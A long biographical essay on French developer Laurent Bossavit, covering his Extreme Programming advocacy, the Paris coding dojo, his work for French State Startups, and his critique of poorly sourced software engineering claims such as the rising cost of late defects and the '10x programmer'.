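# Laurent Bossavit: software developer, agile organiser and critic of weak evidence

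## Career from Extreme Programming to French public services

Laurent Bossavit is a French software developer, consultant and writer. He helped bring Extreme Programming (XP) to France in the early 2000s, co-founded the first coding dojo in Paris, headed the Institut Agile project, and later wrote code for the French state. Outside France he is best known for *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, which traces famous claims about programming to their sources, and some know him as Morendil on the forum LessWrong. He came to that sceptical work after years of teaching, translating and promoting a method whose supporters made many claims of their own.

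### Agile, XP and the 2002 book

XP belongs to Agile, a family of methods in which a team builds software in short cycles and changes the plan as it learns. The movement takes its name from the Agile Manifesto of 2001. The French version, LaBRI's *Manifeste Agile* (2016), puts individuals and their interactions before processes and tools, working software before exhaustive documentation, collaboration with customers before contract negotiation, and adapting to change before following a plan. XP turns these rather abstract priorities into a team's working habits.

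*Gestion de projet eXtreme Programming*, by Bénard, Bossavit and colleagues (Eyrolles, 2002), lists thirteen Extreme Programming practices. Four concern the code. Developers write the simplest thing that could work, keep tidying existing code (refactoring), and write automated tests for each piece of code as they write it, while the customer helps to write tests that define what the finished program must do. Five concern the team: developers work in pairs at one machine and swap partners often, anyone may change any part of the program, everyone follows the same coding rules, the team describes the system through a shared metaphor, and everyone merges their work at least once a day. The last four concern the project as a whole: frequent releases, planning sessions that include the customer, a customer who sits with the team, and working hours that people can keep up.

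The authors acknowledged that hardly any of this was new. Experienced developers already reviewed each other's code and released often. XP pushed each habit as far as it would go and made the habits depend on one another. Because reviewing code was useful, for example, XP had a second person review it while the first typed. The authors had teams of fewer than ten people in mind.

Bossavit wrote the book with Jean-Louis Bénard, Régis Medina and Dominic Williams. Williams had practised XP since 1999 and Medina had run XP projects since 2000, so the book came from people with at most a few years' experience of XP. Eyrolles reissued it in 2005 with a new cover and the same text. The biography on that cover gives Bossavit fifteen years' experience as a developer, project leader or architect. An award notice a year later gives him over twenty years of coding, and an undated biography at Cutter,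 an American publisher of IT research, also gives more than twenty years. Perhaps the larger figure includes programming he did before he ran projects for a living.

The four wrote against the "V-cycle", in which a team completes the requirements, the specification, the design and the program, in that order. They thought this sequence had worked well for bridges and buildings but badly for software. The customer has to specify everything when everyone knows least about the product. The team then works out of sight for months, in what the four called a tunnel, and may deliver what the customer specified rather than what the customer needs. Developers who work alone on their own part of the program get bored and leave. The code also deteriorates where managers can't see it, until each addition costs more than the last.

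They cited a 1994 survey by the Standish Group, an American consultancy, to show the scale of the problem. The survey found that 16% of more than 8,000 projects finished on time and within budget, and that clients or managers abandoned 32%. The authors' only reservation was a passing "if one believes the results".

They were more careful about the cost of change. They thought that phases worked badly, and that so many teams still used them because nearly everyone believes a change costs more the later it comes, perhaps exponentially more. If that is true, it makes sense to specify everything first. But they captioned their drawing of the rising curve the *supposed* cost of change, and suggested in the margin that teams that plan around the curve may end up producing software that fits it. A design that nobody expects to change is expensive to change, and the expense then confirms the belief.

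According to this account, XP's creators had discovered that certain ways of designing and programming keep a program easy to change, so the curve flattens. A team can then postpone each decision until it has real information. Everything else in the method depends on that flat curve, but the authors offered no more measurement for it than for the steep one. They asked readers to replace one unlabelled graph with another. Still, their early doubt about the steep curve was a good one. A related claim, that a defect costs many times more to fix the later someone finds it, became a main target of *Leprechauns*.

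Kent Beck, who created XP with Ward Cunningham and Ron Jeffries, wrote the preface and devoted it to culture. He explained that parts of XP try to bridge the cultures of programmers and American companies, and that those parts will not work everywhere. He credited the four authors with combining the basic elements of XP with their own experience in France.

The book's French context is clearest in the chapter on contracts. A fixed-price contract depends on both sides knowing at the start what the supplier will deliver, while XP is based on the premise that they don't. The usual French alternative, paying for developers' time, has its own limits, so Bénard and colleagues worked through a hybrid of the two. They were fairly honest, for advocates, about the difficulties of XP. They listed a "Cartesian" national culture and the need to convert finance departments among the obstacles in France,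 and wondered whether having the customer on site was the most unattainable practice of all. Their case study of an industrial project has a section on slowing down and another on disillusionment.

In a note of thanks, Bossavit wrote that he still did not know whether to curse the founders of Extreme Programming for taking away his illusions or thank them for opening his eyes, but he chose to thank them.

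### Building a French community

Bossavit also translated Beck's *Extreme Programming Explained* into French. The best dated record of his work in this period is InfoQ's *Recognition Awards Presented at Agile2006* (2006), a news item from a conference in Minneapolis. By then he had started the French XP community's first regular meetings and was hosting its mailing list and wiki. The item also credits him with the translation and describes the Eyrolles volume as the first French book on XP, but it gives no years for the translation, the list or the meetings.

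Two books were already available in French, but Bossavit recalled in 2009 that he could not have learned XP from books and articles alone. He was writing in a call for award nominations from the Agile Alliance, the movement's international association. He had learned XP by taking part in Cunningham's original wiki, the English-language XP mailing list and European conferences. He also felt a large debt to Jerry Weinberg, who had gathered people interested in the human side of software. The French list, wiki and meetings gave French programmers the same kind of place to learn.

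### The coding dojo

The coding dojo takes that idea further. In 2003 the American programmer Dave Thomas proposed the "code kata", a small programming exercise to repeat for practice, named after the set forms of martial arts. Bossavit replied in 2004 with a short text titled "Object dojo". He pointed out that someone who wants to learn judo goes to the nearest dojo for an hour a week for two years. More years may bring a black belt, which only marks the start of another stage. To learn object programming (the style used in languages such as Java), the same person would pick a three-day course from a training firm's catalogue. Bossavit liked Thomas's exercises, but he also wanted programmers to have a place to meet and practise together regularly.

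Over a meal, fellow programmer Emmanuel Gaillot asked Bossavit whether he had been joking. Bossavit was serious, and Gaillot proposed that they do it. On 2 November 2004, a small group discussed what form it should take and decided that no company would own it. Epiconcept, a software firm, lent the room and the projector.

The participants worked in pairs at the first session, on 13 December 2004, and generally agreed that it was horrible. They began the second, on 10 January 2005, by discussing what had gone wrong, and decided that the whole group would work on one problem together from then on. Every later session began with a review of the previous one. The group was correcting a bad plan as XP recommends, by trying something, looking at the result and changing it.

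Later in 2005 they took the idea to the XP 2005 conference. In *The Coder's Dojo*, a workshop abstract, Bossavit and Gaillot (2005) reused the judo comparison, adding "Nuts to that" after the mention of the three-day course. They insisted that acquiring coding skills is not a matter of instant gratification. They invited participants to discover a better way of teaching, but had no results to report yet.

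*The Dojo we had last evening was very instructive*, a participant's blog post (etorreborre, 2006), describes an evening once the format had settled. Eleven people gathered around one computer and a projector. After a recap of the previous session, they brainstormed subjects and voted on one. Then two people sat at the machine, one typing and the other advising. Every five minutes the adviser took over the keyboard and somebody new came up from the audience. The pair had to write a test before the code to satisfy it. Watchers could only ask for an explanation or object that the work had drifted off the subject. Nobody was there to be productive, and they stopped after two hours at most.

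Bossavit ran that session strictly enough for the blogger etorreborre to call him an "integrist", an anglicised French word for a hard-liner. etorreborre enjoyed the session but wondered why anyone would run a test that must fail because the code it calls does not exist yet. The usual answer is that a test which passes at that point is not testing anything. Afterwards, Bossavit talked to the group about Winston Royce's article, which contains the first diagram of the step-by-step "waterfall" process, and about what else Royce had written in it. It seems that Bossavit was already checking original sources in 2006.

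The coding dojo spread mostly through people who had attended one. In *The Coding Dojo Handbook*, the programmer Emily Bache (2013) credited Bossavit with the idea. She attended her first dojo with him and Gaillot in 2005, brought Bossavit to her workplace to show her colleagues, and went on to run sessions for user groups, conferences and eventually paying clients. A group in São Paulo started in July 2007, according to the Coding Dojo community's list. The community's definition page, *CodingDojo*, consists of Bossavit's judo paragraph and his name.

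Bache thought coding dojos worked, though she acknowledged that some sessions had failed. In one story from her handbook, a roomful of experts at a 2008 conference heckled whoever had the keyboard, the code kept switching from one idea to another, and the group made almost no progress. She was arguing from her own experience of running dojos, which is reasonable for a handbook but leaves the original comparison, two years of weekly judo against three days of Java, as an analogy. A test would have to compare programmers who practised in a dojo with programmers who spent the same hours some other way.

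Coding Dojo's *Paris Dojo* also dates the Paris group's founding to December 2004 and describes its sessions as usually weekly. The group took a break around 2014 and started again in 2015. It stopped for the lockdown of March 2020, tried meeting online for part of 2021, and has met in person since May 2022.

### The Gordon Pask Award and Institut Agile

Bossavit received one of the two Gordon Pask Awards for contributions to Agile practice at the Minneapolis conference in 2006. The other went jointly to Steve Freeman and Nat Pryce, British programmers who worked on jMock, a tool for testing code. The prize included a cheque for US$5,000. InfoQ reported that when Bossavit accepted the award, he told an audience of more than a thousand that he wanted to make software development a noble job, like being a fireman or an astronaut.

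The award is named after Gordon Pask, a cybernetician. Its founder, Brian Marick, believed that the cyberneticians had come to nothing because they never raised a second generation, and he wanted Agile to avoid that. The committee therefore looked for people whom others in the field should emulate but who were not yet regulars on the conference circuit, and it passed over well-qualified nominees who it thought did not need the help. By 2009 the Agile Alliance was paying for each winner to travel to two conferences on two continents. Bossavit's prize is evidence of what his peers thought of his teaching, organising and promise, but not of whether XP works.

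In the 2009 call for nominations, Bossavit endorsed the award as a past winner and praised the Agile community for making room for new voices. Leanpub's undated author biography, *Laurent Bossavit*, describes him as a former member of the Agile Alliance's board but does not date his term.

The same biography describes him as head of Institut Agile, after some twenty years as a developer and a few as an independent consultant. Through the institute, Bossavit wanted to make Agile development better established as a research topic and as a discipline, and to create a healthier market for the clients and suppliers who use its practices. These aims are in some tension, because someone trying to grow a market has some reason to hope that the research will be favourable.

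Bossavit seems to have been serious about the research. InfoQ's *Laurent Bossavit on Creating an Archive of Agile Knowledge* (2013), an interview from an Agile Alliance conference, describes the institute as a project to collect empirical evidence on the benefits and limitations of Agile practices. Studying one practice at a time is a sensible way to do this. "Does Agile work?" is close to unanswerable, because one team may write tests and never pair while another does the reverse, and both will call themselves Agile. A researcher can at least try to measure whether pairs leave fewer defects than people working alone.

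### State Startups

When that interview appeared in December 2013, Bossavit was no longer coding full-time and divided his days between the institute and helping Agile teams. According to GOTOpia's *Laurent Bossavit*, an undated biography that appears to be later, he was again coding for most of the working week, at a stage when many engineers have moved into management. He returned to coding by joining the State Startups, then part of the French Prime Minister's modernisation programme. The biography does not date the move, but it probably came after 2013.

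A State Startup has no capital or legal existence of its own. According to beta.gouv.fr's *About us*, it begins with a point of friction between citizens and an administration, and with a civil servant willing to push for a fix, whom the programme calls an "intrapreneur". The programme hires a team of two to four around that person, on short contracts or as freelancers, and gives them six months to prove that a digital service can improve matters. In an undated guide for administrations, beta.gouv.fr put the average cost of those six months at €150,000, enough for one full-time developer and an experienced coach. If the service has an effect, the administration behind it commits to funding further work and raising the budget. The team stays for as long as the product exists, whereas in big government IT departments a project team usually builds the system and then hands it over for maintenance.

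The approach began inside the government's modernisation secretariat. Élisa Révah, who wrote up a session about it, described Pierre Pezziardi as the secretariat's entrepreneur in residence and Henri Verdier, the state's digital director, as Pezziardi's influential ally. The first State Startup rebuilt the national open data portal, data.gouv.fr, in 2013. The incubator beta.gouv.fr followed in 2015.

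The programme has much in common with the 2002 book, including the small team, the early release and the client's representative in the room. It traces its method to product management and "lean startup" practice, not to XP, so XP may not be a direct source. The resemblance is still strong in places. Mes Aides, a website where people can check which benefits they could claim, started in February 2014 and went public that September. It covered seven benefits at first, with 70 automated tests from partner agencies. As it grew to 28 benefits, the number of tests rose above 600. Charities and even individuals in unusual situations supplied some of them, much as customers write the acceptance tests in XP.

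The programme has since grown large. According to beta.gouv.fr's official annual review, *Bilan 2025* (2026), 19 incubators were active across ministries and public bodies in January 2026. They had 280 services, of which 217 were under way and 63 had been made permanent, and another 24 ideas were under investigation. Reinvestment is still decided every six months on measured impact. About one investigation in three goes no further. The programme presents this as a sign that it can drop weak ideas early, but concedes that some products stop because nobody could find a sponsor or put a team together.

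The programme also shows signs of strain. The state's digital directorate, which runs it, put in €4.3 million in 2025, down from €5.8 million the year before, though partner administrations also pay for their own services. The programme had 1,342 active members in January 2026, compared with more than 1,500 at the start of 2025, according to a white paper from beta.gouv.fr. Of the projects that received money from the directorate's funds, 77% achieved at least 80% of the objectives set at the start of their support. The target was for 80% of projects to do so.

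The directorate also decides which services have "national impact". It has recognised 36 in ten years, including six in 2025. Its criteria are public (use across the whole country, significant impact and compliance with quality standards), but it is assessing its own programme. Some of the results are meaningful without the label. In courts that use Selexpert, a service for appointing expert witnesses, fewer than 6% of assignments are now refused, down from 40%.

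It is hard to tell how much of this is Bossavit's doing. The early portfolio included OpenFisca, free software that turns tax and benefit law into code. OpenFisca's *The open source platform which turns law into software* explains that citizens can use it to find out what they owe or could claim, and ministries can use it to estimate what a reform would cost. GOTOpia reports only that Bossavit joined the initiative and spent most of his time there writing code. It doesn't name a product, so there is too little evidence to credit him with a part in OpenFisca or Mes Aides.

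## Tracing citations: the claim that late bugs cost more

Bossavit found the subject of his best-known book while looking for proof that Agile practices work. The search was part of his job at Institut Agile, he recalled in an interview, Glitch's *The 10X Programmer, and other Myths* (2015). He also looked into claims that came up alongside those practices, such as the rising cost of defects, and went back to old articles to see who had measured what. Some references led only to other references, and he concluded that in many cases somebody along the way had made the evidence up.

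He self-published the result as *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering* on Leanpub, a site where authors can sell a book before they finish it. Readers who bought the incomplete text in 2012 were entitled to free updates. Scott Duncan's review of the book lists that edition at 144 pages. The current one has 158, and its sales page still lists it as a work in progress.

A leprechaun is a claim that people repeat as established fact even though nobody can find the evidence or the evidence does not support it. Besides the defect-cost claim, Bossavit examines the 10x claim, the "cone of uncertainty" around early estimates, the usual history of the waterfall process, and the "software crisis" that supposedly dooms most large projects. One chapter is a tutorial in leprechaun hunting, and two of the appendices go through the references for the 10x and defect-cost claims.

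He compares this to the telephone game, in which a message changes a little each time someone passes it on. A claim without good data behind it may still be true, and he told Glitch that he was not calling the 10x claim false, only unsupported. He objects to such claims because they are easy to remember and work as "curiosity stoppers", since managers who think they already know why projects fail see no reason to find out.

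The defect-cost claim was a convenient target for Bossavit, an Agile advocate who had already doubted a version of it in 2002, so it matters whether people with less at stake get the same results. He also criticised Agile, however, writing in a LessWrong discussion that it might one day become a healthy discipline but was still far from being one.

### The method

Bossavit starts by taking a distinctive phrase from a text that makes the claim and searching for its exact wording. He sorts the results by date to see roughly when the wording began to circulate. He then follows the references in the earliest texts, and the references in the works they cite, until he reaches a measurement or a dead end. If he finds a source, he reads it to learn what somebody measured and whether later authors describe it correctly.

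Bossavit uses copied mistakes to work out who read what. Copying a correct reference without opening the work leaves no trace, but two authors are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. *Degrees of intellectual dishonesty* (2016), which he posted as Morendil, gives an example. In 2007 Joe Marasco credited some cost figures to "Pressman and Grady" without naming a work by either. In 2010 April Ritscher, at Microsoft, used nearly the same sentence with the same pair of names. Bossavit concluded that Ritscher had taken the words from Marasco and may never have read Pressman or Grady.

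The inference is good but not conclusive. Both authors could have copied a third text, and the earliest search result may not be the earliest use, because a search engine finds only what is online. He therefore still has to read the source.

### Grady's chart

The Grady of that pair is Robert Grady. Bossavit had already written about him in *Diseased disciplines* (2012), a LessWrong post that opens with a story about medicine. In the story, many authors cite a paper to show that a disease contracted at age 10 becomes harder to treat the later a doctor detects it. When somebody finally obtains the paper, its chart instead covers patients whose disease was detected at 50, and shows that treatment fails more often the younger they were when they contracted it.

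Bossavit then admitted that the field was software engineering. He had moved the story to medicine so that readers would see its structure before they knew whose reputation was at stake. He argued that anyone who had felt outraged on behalf of patients should still feel outraged. The trick is effective, although some of the outrage surely comes from imagining harm to patients, and a badly cited chart about bugs does not kill anyone directly.

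The real document is a set of slides that Grady presented at a 1999 conference. Authors who cite it usually print a chart of what it costs to correct a *requirements* defect, depending on whether the team finds it during requirements, design, coding, testing or operation. Grady's own chart covers only defects found after release and compares them by the phase in which they arose.

This table shows why the difference matters. The numbers are invented, and stand for hours of repair work per defect.

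| Introduced in | Found in requirements | Found in design | Found in code | Found in test | Found after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Design | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Code | – | – | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Test | – | – | – | 1 | 2 |

The usual chart is the top row. Grady's is the last column, with each figure divided by the cost of an immediate repair (always one hour here, so the division changes nothing). The row and the column share only the 12, so the rest of the row can't be worked out from the column. If the top row ran 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 instead, Grady's chart would look the same, but a manager should behave differently. With the numbers in the table, a team can leave a requirements mistake until testing at no extra cost, whereas with the other row each phase of delay adds to the cost, and long reviews of the requirements may save more than they cost.

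Bossavit's medical version leaves out a detail that weakens his case a little. According to Grady's axis label, the chart compares the cost of fixing a defect after release with the cost of fixing the same kind of defect shortly after somebody made it. So it bears on whether fixes cost more after release, but it can't support the steps before release that the usual chart also shows.

The data have a worse problem. Grady had described a study in the *Hewlett-Packard Journal* in April 1989, and Bossavit quotes his admission that it "didn't accurately record the engineering times to fix the defects". Grady used averages from several other studies instead. Bossavit presumes that the 1999 slides report the same study, because Grady had retired by then and was summarising earlier results. If Bossavit is right, anyone who cites Grady as new confirmation of the older studies counts them twice.

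Some LessWrong readers pointed out that both charts fit the same loose idea that bugs get worse with age. The reply in the thread was that this fit lets the mistake survive, because people who already believe the idea don't look closely at the chart. For example, IfSQ's *Catching defects during testing is 10 times more expensive* lists Grady's slides among the sources for a claim about errors found during system testing, a phase that Grady's chart does not cover.

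The programmer Graham Lee provided the best outside check. He had reprinted a defect-cost table from Steve McConnell's *Code Complete* in his own book, and Bossavit's book made him suspicious of the table. Lee thought that dropping it on the authority of another book would repeat his original mistake, so he went through McConnell's references himself. *An apology to readers of Test-Driven iOS Development* records what he found. One reference supported its numbers with "later studies" that drew on the same companies' data as the earlier ones. Another gave figures for all changes, not just defects. Grady's slides contained no primary data.

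Only a report from Hughes Aircraft had useful numbers, covering 38,000 bugs. When Lee rearranged them to match McConnell's table, costs rose and fell repeatedly, and a fix in system test usually cost more than one in maintenance. Bossavit had read the Hughes data in much the same way. Lee could not get one of the books on the list, but he found no basis for the table and apologised to his readers for printing it.

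### The institute at IBM

Roger Pressman's textbook *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach* has sold over three million copies. Pressman put the cost of correcting an error at 1 unit if it is found during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing, and 67 after release. Later editions changed the last figure to "between 60 and 100". He wrote that the ratios came from actual cost data on large projects, and cited 1981 course notes from the IBM Systems Sciences Institute.

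Bossavit searched for the institute and found that it was a training programme. *The IBM Systems Science Institute*, his note on the search, quotes Claude Burrill, who worked there and described it as an educational organisation within IBM that offered advanced courses. It was operating in Los Angeles by 1967 and changed its name before 1982. An instructor there may well have shown real data from somewhere, but nobody has found it, and it can't be more recent than 1981.

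Bossavit judged Pressman only mildly at fault. Course notes were a poor source, but the field was young in 1982. He was more bothered that Pressman kept the figures in edition after edition without finding a better source.

He was harsher about some of the later authors. But he found no fault with a 1995 article by van Megen and a colleague, which cited the course notes as "summarised in Pressman 1992", so a reader could see every link. In 2003 Dan Geer and colleagues called the course notes a "monograph" and left Pressman out. In 2006 Mukesh Soni wrote on a business website that the institute "has reported" the figures, so numbers that Pressman had taken from a class now appeared to be the findings of an IBM research body.

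Soni's sentence makes no sense, which made it easy to trace. According to Soni, an error found after release costs four to five times as much as one found during design, and up to 100 times more than one found in the maintenance phase. But maintenance is the period after release, and the chart beside the sentence shows errors found in maintenance costing 100 times as much as those found in design. Bossavit searched for part of the sentence and found about 130 web pages, two books and nine scholarly articles. In *Pressman Ratios*, his note on the search, he treats the copying as strong evidence that these writers had read nothing from IBM and probably not Pressman either.

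His worst case is a 2014 conference paper, which stated that "researchers at the IBM Systems Science Institute" had put the ratio at 200 to 1 in 2009, decades after the institute lost that name. The white paper it cited came from a different part of IBM and took its data from a 1988 article by Barry Boehm and Philip Papaccio of the defence contractor TRW.

Bossavit insisted that he was condemning behaviour, not people, but words like "mendacity" make that distinction hard to maintain. He also took most of his examples from a Google search for the claim, so they show that careless citation happens, even in peer-reviewed work, but not how common it is.

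### The price of an average defect

Pressman replaced the IBM figures in his seventh edition, in 2010. The new figures put the average cost of fixing a defect at $139, $455, $977, $7,136 and $14,102, from the earliest phase to the latest. Bossavit calls them the Wolverton ratios, after an author in their citation chain, and thinks they are worse than the figures they replaced. Some of them date from before 1977. He found that Cigital, the company whose version Pressman used, had made up the $14,102. An earlier study in the chain had counted all changes to a program together, so nobody could have extracted the cost of fixing defects from it. Even if $977 had been right in 1977, inflation alone would have raised it to about $3,265 by 2010.

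In his note on the Wolverton ratios, Bossavit also dismisses the idea of an average defect as absurd. He explained under the 2016 post that people get such an average by dividing a total cost by the number of recorded defects, then averaging the result over organisations that work in entirely different ways. On LessWrong he listed the costs that go into the total: noticing the fault, locating it, working out a change and adapting the rest of the program. After release there may also be damage to users and the expense of a new version. These costs vary with the product and don't rise and fall together.

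A LessWrong commenter invented the example of a web service with a design flaw that makes it unusable for colour-blind customers. The repair takes five minutes, while the flaw loses the company $83,220 a year. This bug doesn't cost more to fix late, but the company loses more money the longer it waits.

Capers Jones (2021), in *Software Quality Metrics*, gives another reason to distrust cost per defect, which is that testing has fixed costs. Suppose a round of tests costs $10,000 to prepare and run. That adds $100 to the cost of each defect if the testers find 100, and $2,000 if they find five. Teams usually find fewer bugs towards the end of a project, so late bugs look more expensive even when every repair takes the same time. According to Jones, studies that timed the repairs found little difference between early and late bugs, with some exceptions.

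### Objections

Several LessWrong readers thought that one misquoted chart could not justify calling software engineering a "diseased discipline". Bossavit replied that he kept finding the same pattern in the other claims he examined for the book. The extra cases support his argument, but he found them by looking for weak claims. To show that the whole discipline is diseased, he would need to take a fair sample of its important claims and count how many fail.

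Another reader argued that software engineering isn't an academic discipline. About 1.3 million software engineers worked in the United States in 2008, and 827 people attended the field's main research conference. Most programmers learn from managers, consultants and tribal wisdom. The reader had worked on Space Shuttle software at NASA, where managers regularly quoted the defect-cost figures to justify all the reviews. A claim can spread this way among people who don't read journals, which is a reason to care about a bad figure in a best-selling textbook.

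In July 2021, a practitioner with about 35 years' experience left the angriest objection in a comment on the 2016 post. The commenter had once owned a series of reports, some from IBM, in which companies had measured defect costs, and remembered that they roughly agreed with Pressman. The commenter also had the first edition of Pressman's book, and pointed out that it came out in 1982, not 1987, and gave the cost after release as 67 units. Bossavit had assumed that the figures were the same in every edition. He accepted both corrections and edited the post.

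He also asked for the reports and promised to correct or retract his own writing if they supported the figures, but none appeared in the thread. The data may have existed, but readers can't verify it from someone's memory. The commenter also argued that late bugs obviously cost more once you add up the trouble to users, the support team and the repair. That is a good argument about the total cost of having a bug, but Pressman's ratios are only about the cost of correcting it.

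Derek Jones, who collects public data on software engineering, agreed with much of the criticism but blamed sloppiness and ignorance more than dishonesty. He easily convinced people in industry that their folklore was based on dodgy data, but they were visibly let down when he had nothing to replace it with. He wanted researchers to get repair costs from companies in many lines of business, and didn't think it worth talking people out of a belief until he could offer a better one.

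Bossavit answered that data are only as good as the ideas that guide their collection. A researcher who believes in an average cost per defect will collect totals, divide them and learn nothing. Bossavit thought people could get used to saying "we just don't know". Derek Jones is probably right about what persuades a manager, but a manager who knows that the 100-to-1 ratio is unsupported can at least stop using it to justify paying for reviews.

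### What later studies found

Some of the claim's supporters had already softened it. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Barry Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than one during requirements and design. They added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5 to 1. Bossavit acknowledged that Boehm's books contain some project data, but found them much less convincing than the later citations suggest.

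Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced the literature again in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) and reached a similar view. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. They found nine sources based on real project data, but the raw data were usually no longer available. They also found that, of nine sets of figures listed as the results of studies in a 2004 NASA report, only one was based on real data from several projects and four came from fictitious examples.

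They then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes, along with the phase where each defect arose and the phase where they removed it. This is the kind of table that Grady's chart could not supply. It gives the median minutes per defect for some of the phases:

| Introduced in | Design inspection | Code inspection | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
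|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 9 | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 8 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | – | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Menzies and colleagues found nothing close to a hundredfold rise. Only one difference in the whole data set passed their statistical tests: defects from the planning phase took 24 minutes in unit test, against 8 in a requirements review. They calculated the time per defect by dividing the whole time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it found. Capers Jones's argument implies that this method tends to exaggerate the cost of late defects, which makes the lack of a large rise more convincing.

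The study does not settle the matter. Repair times varied so much that it could have missed a twofold or threefold rise, and requirements defects did take longer to fix in the last two kinds of test. Most of the projects were small, with a median length of about two months. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method that relies on careful reviews and record-keeping. Two of the authors disclosed that they worked for the institute that developed it. Most importantly, the data stop at delivery, and the most dramatic versions of the claim are about bugs found after that.

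Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking a design), reviewed the question in a July 2021 issue of his newsletter *Computer Things*. He credited Bossavit with exposing the IBM figures. Bossavit had shown only that nobody can find the data, but Wayne wrote that as far as anybody knows the chart is "completely made up".

Wayne found that the better studies conflicted and defined defects differently, with one definition broad enough to include a misspelled word. He still tentatively thought that late bugs cost more. In a study by Dewayne Perry, the bugs that took six days or more to fix were mostly problems such as features that interfere with one another or poor performance across a whole system. Wayne thought these were easier to catch in the requirements or in a model of the design than in finished code. He admitted that he had not checked these papers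 for major mistakes, and that he makes his living from teaching people to catch mistakes early.

His evidence is mainly about which bugs are expensive to fix, and much less about how delay affects the cost of fixing a given bug. A design flaw may take a week to repair no matter when somebody finds it. To measure the effect of delay, a researcher would have to compare similar flaws found at different times, including after release.

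## Checking experiments and economic estimates

When a citation chain does end in a real measurement, Bossavit has to judge what the researchers measured, on whom and in what conditions, and whether the result still applies. He first did this with the 10x claim. In a podcast interview, Ruby Rogues' *226 RR The Leprechauns of Software Engineering with Laurent Bossavit*, he said the claim had always annoyed him because it seemed to treat good programming as an inborn gift and training as a waste of money. He admitted that he had probably looked harder for evidence against it than for it.

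### The 1968 experiment

The claim goes back to Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant, who were studying a different question. In the 1960s most programmers worked "offline", handing in a program and waiting for the computer's output. The three researchers wanted to know whether people would be more productive "online", at a terminal connected to the machine. Their best-known figures come from twelve experienced programmers, who each wrote two programs, debugging one online and the other offline.

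Online work gave slightly better results, but the differences between individuals were far larger, which surprised the researchers. In *Origins of 10X*, McConnell puts the ratio between best and worst at about 20 to 1 for coding time, 25 to 1 for debugging time and 5 to 1 for program size.

One problem with these ratios is that some of the programmers used a low-level language, close to the machine's own instructions, and others a high-level one. McConnell acknowledges this but maintains that the gap is still more than tenfold after allowing for it. In a 1999 report, the German computer scientist Lutz Prechelt called the most quoted ratio, 28 to 1 for debugging, a misleading legend. It compared a slow programmer who worked offline with a fast one who worked online, so it included part of the effect that the researchers had set out to measure.

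Prechelt also objected to comparing extremes at all. Suppose five programmers take 2, 4, 5, 6 and 20 hours over the same task. The fastest is ten times as fast as the slowest, but only two and a half times as fast as the median. Without the 20-hour programmer, the ratio of slowest to fastest falls to 3 to 1. When Prechelt collected timings from many later experiments and compared the slowest quarter of each group with the fastest quarter, the typical ratio was only a few to one.

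Bossavit made a similar point on the Ruby Rogues podcast. He said that the research compares the best programmers with the worst, and that almost any programmer is ten times better than somebody. People who look for a "10x programmer" usually imagine someone ten times better than average.

### The dispute with McConnell and Wilson

McConnell wrote a chapter on the 10x claim for *Making Software*, a 2010 collection of research-based essays edited by Andy Oram and Greg Wilson. He said that many other studies had confirmed the 1968 finding, and cited eight publications. Bossavit responded in French that year, and in English in January 2011, with *Fact and folklore in software engineering*.

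He drew on the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour, who argued that researchers first state a new result with qualifications ("preliminary work suggests that…"), then drop them as others confirm the result and start to use it. Eventually people rely on it without citing a study, as they do when they boil water. But forty years after the 10x claim appeared, people still introduced it with "numerous studies have shown", and no employer had a proven way of using it to identify the best candidates.

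He also doubted that anyone knew what "productivity" meant. Researchers used to count lines of code, but a programmer who finds a way to avoid building a complicated feature writes very few lines and saves the team weeks. Other programmers do so much damage that their contribution is negative, and a ratio can't express that. He later told Glitch that the studies often used small groups and were done under outdated conditions, with programmers who wrote Fortran or COBOL and sometimes waited until the next day for results.

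Bossavit concluded only that nobody had demonstrated differences of that size, and said he was "most emphatically not claiming" that they don't exist. But earlier in the article, under the heading "How to cheat with citations", he had accused McConnell of passing off an opinion as science.

McConnell checked the citations one by one and found several mistakes. Bossavit had criticised Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister's book *Peopleware*, but the citation was to an earlier paper of theirs. He had described a journal article by David Card as an executive report, and had missed a graph in it that showed gaps of 8.8 to 1 and 21.6 to 1 between programmers. He had not looked at one of the eight works. But McConnell's complaint that Bossavit thought the 1968 study covered only debugging seems unfair, because the English article mentions that the researchers recorded coding times.

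Wilson sided with McConnell in *McConnell Responds to Bossavit* (2011). He thought McConnell had read the literature, whereas Bossavit admitted in several places that he had not, and he praised McConnell for avoiding personal attacks. Bossavit found this hard to reconcile with Wilson's 2009 remark that an academic publication would probably reject nearly all of the 10x studies. But he conceded that he had carelessly implied cheating, and he came to believe that McConnell had used the citations in good faith, which worried him more. His article now opens with a note that he no longer stands by it and that the book makes the case much better.

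McConnell's account was clearly the more accurate, but his defence also shows how little independent evidence there was. By his own account, one of the eight publications uses the same data as Card's article. Another summarises earlier studies and repeats their ratios, including the 28 to 1 usually quoted from 1968. He conceded that a third was not the clearest citation and that he should have cited Barry Boehm's 1981 book. That book and the remaining Boehm citation describe two versions of one cost model, which compares teams and gives ratios of 4.18 and 5.3. A book by Harlan Mills contains experience reports. This leaves three original sets of measurements on individuals, from Card, from DeMarco and Lister, and from a 1981 debugging study of 60 programmers by Bill Curtis.

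DeMarco and Lister's experiment is probably the best of them. They had 166 professionals do the same assignment at their own desks. Bossavit thought these conditions too loose, while McConnell thought the interruptions made the results more realistic. Both have a point, because a noisy office is part of real work but also causes some of the difference in speed. Among those who finished, the best were 5.6 times as fast as the worst. McConnell gets a ratio above ten by including the roughly one in ten who never finished, which makes it "essentially infinite". That is arithmetically true, but by the same reasoning any test that somebody fails would support the 10x claim.

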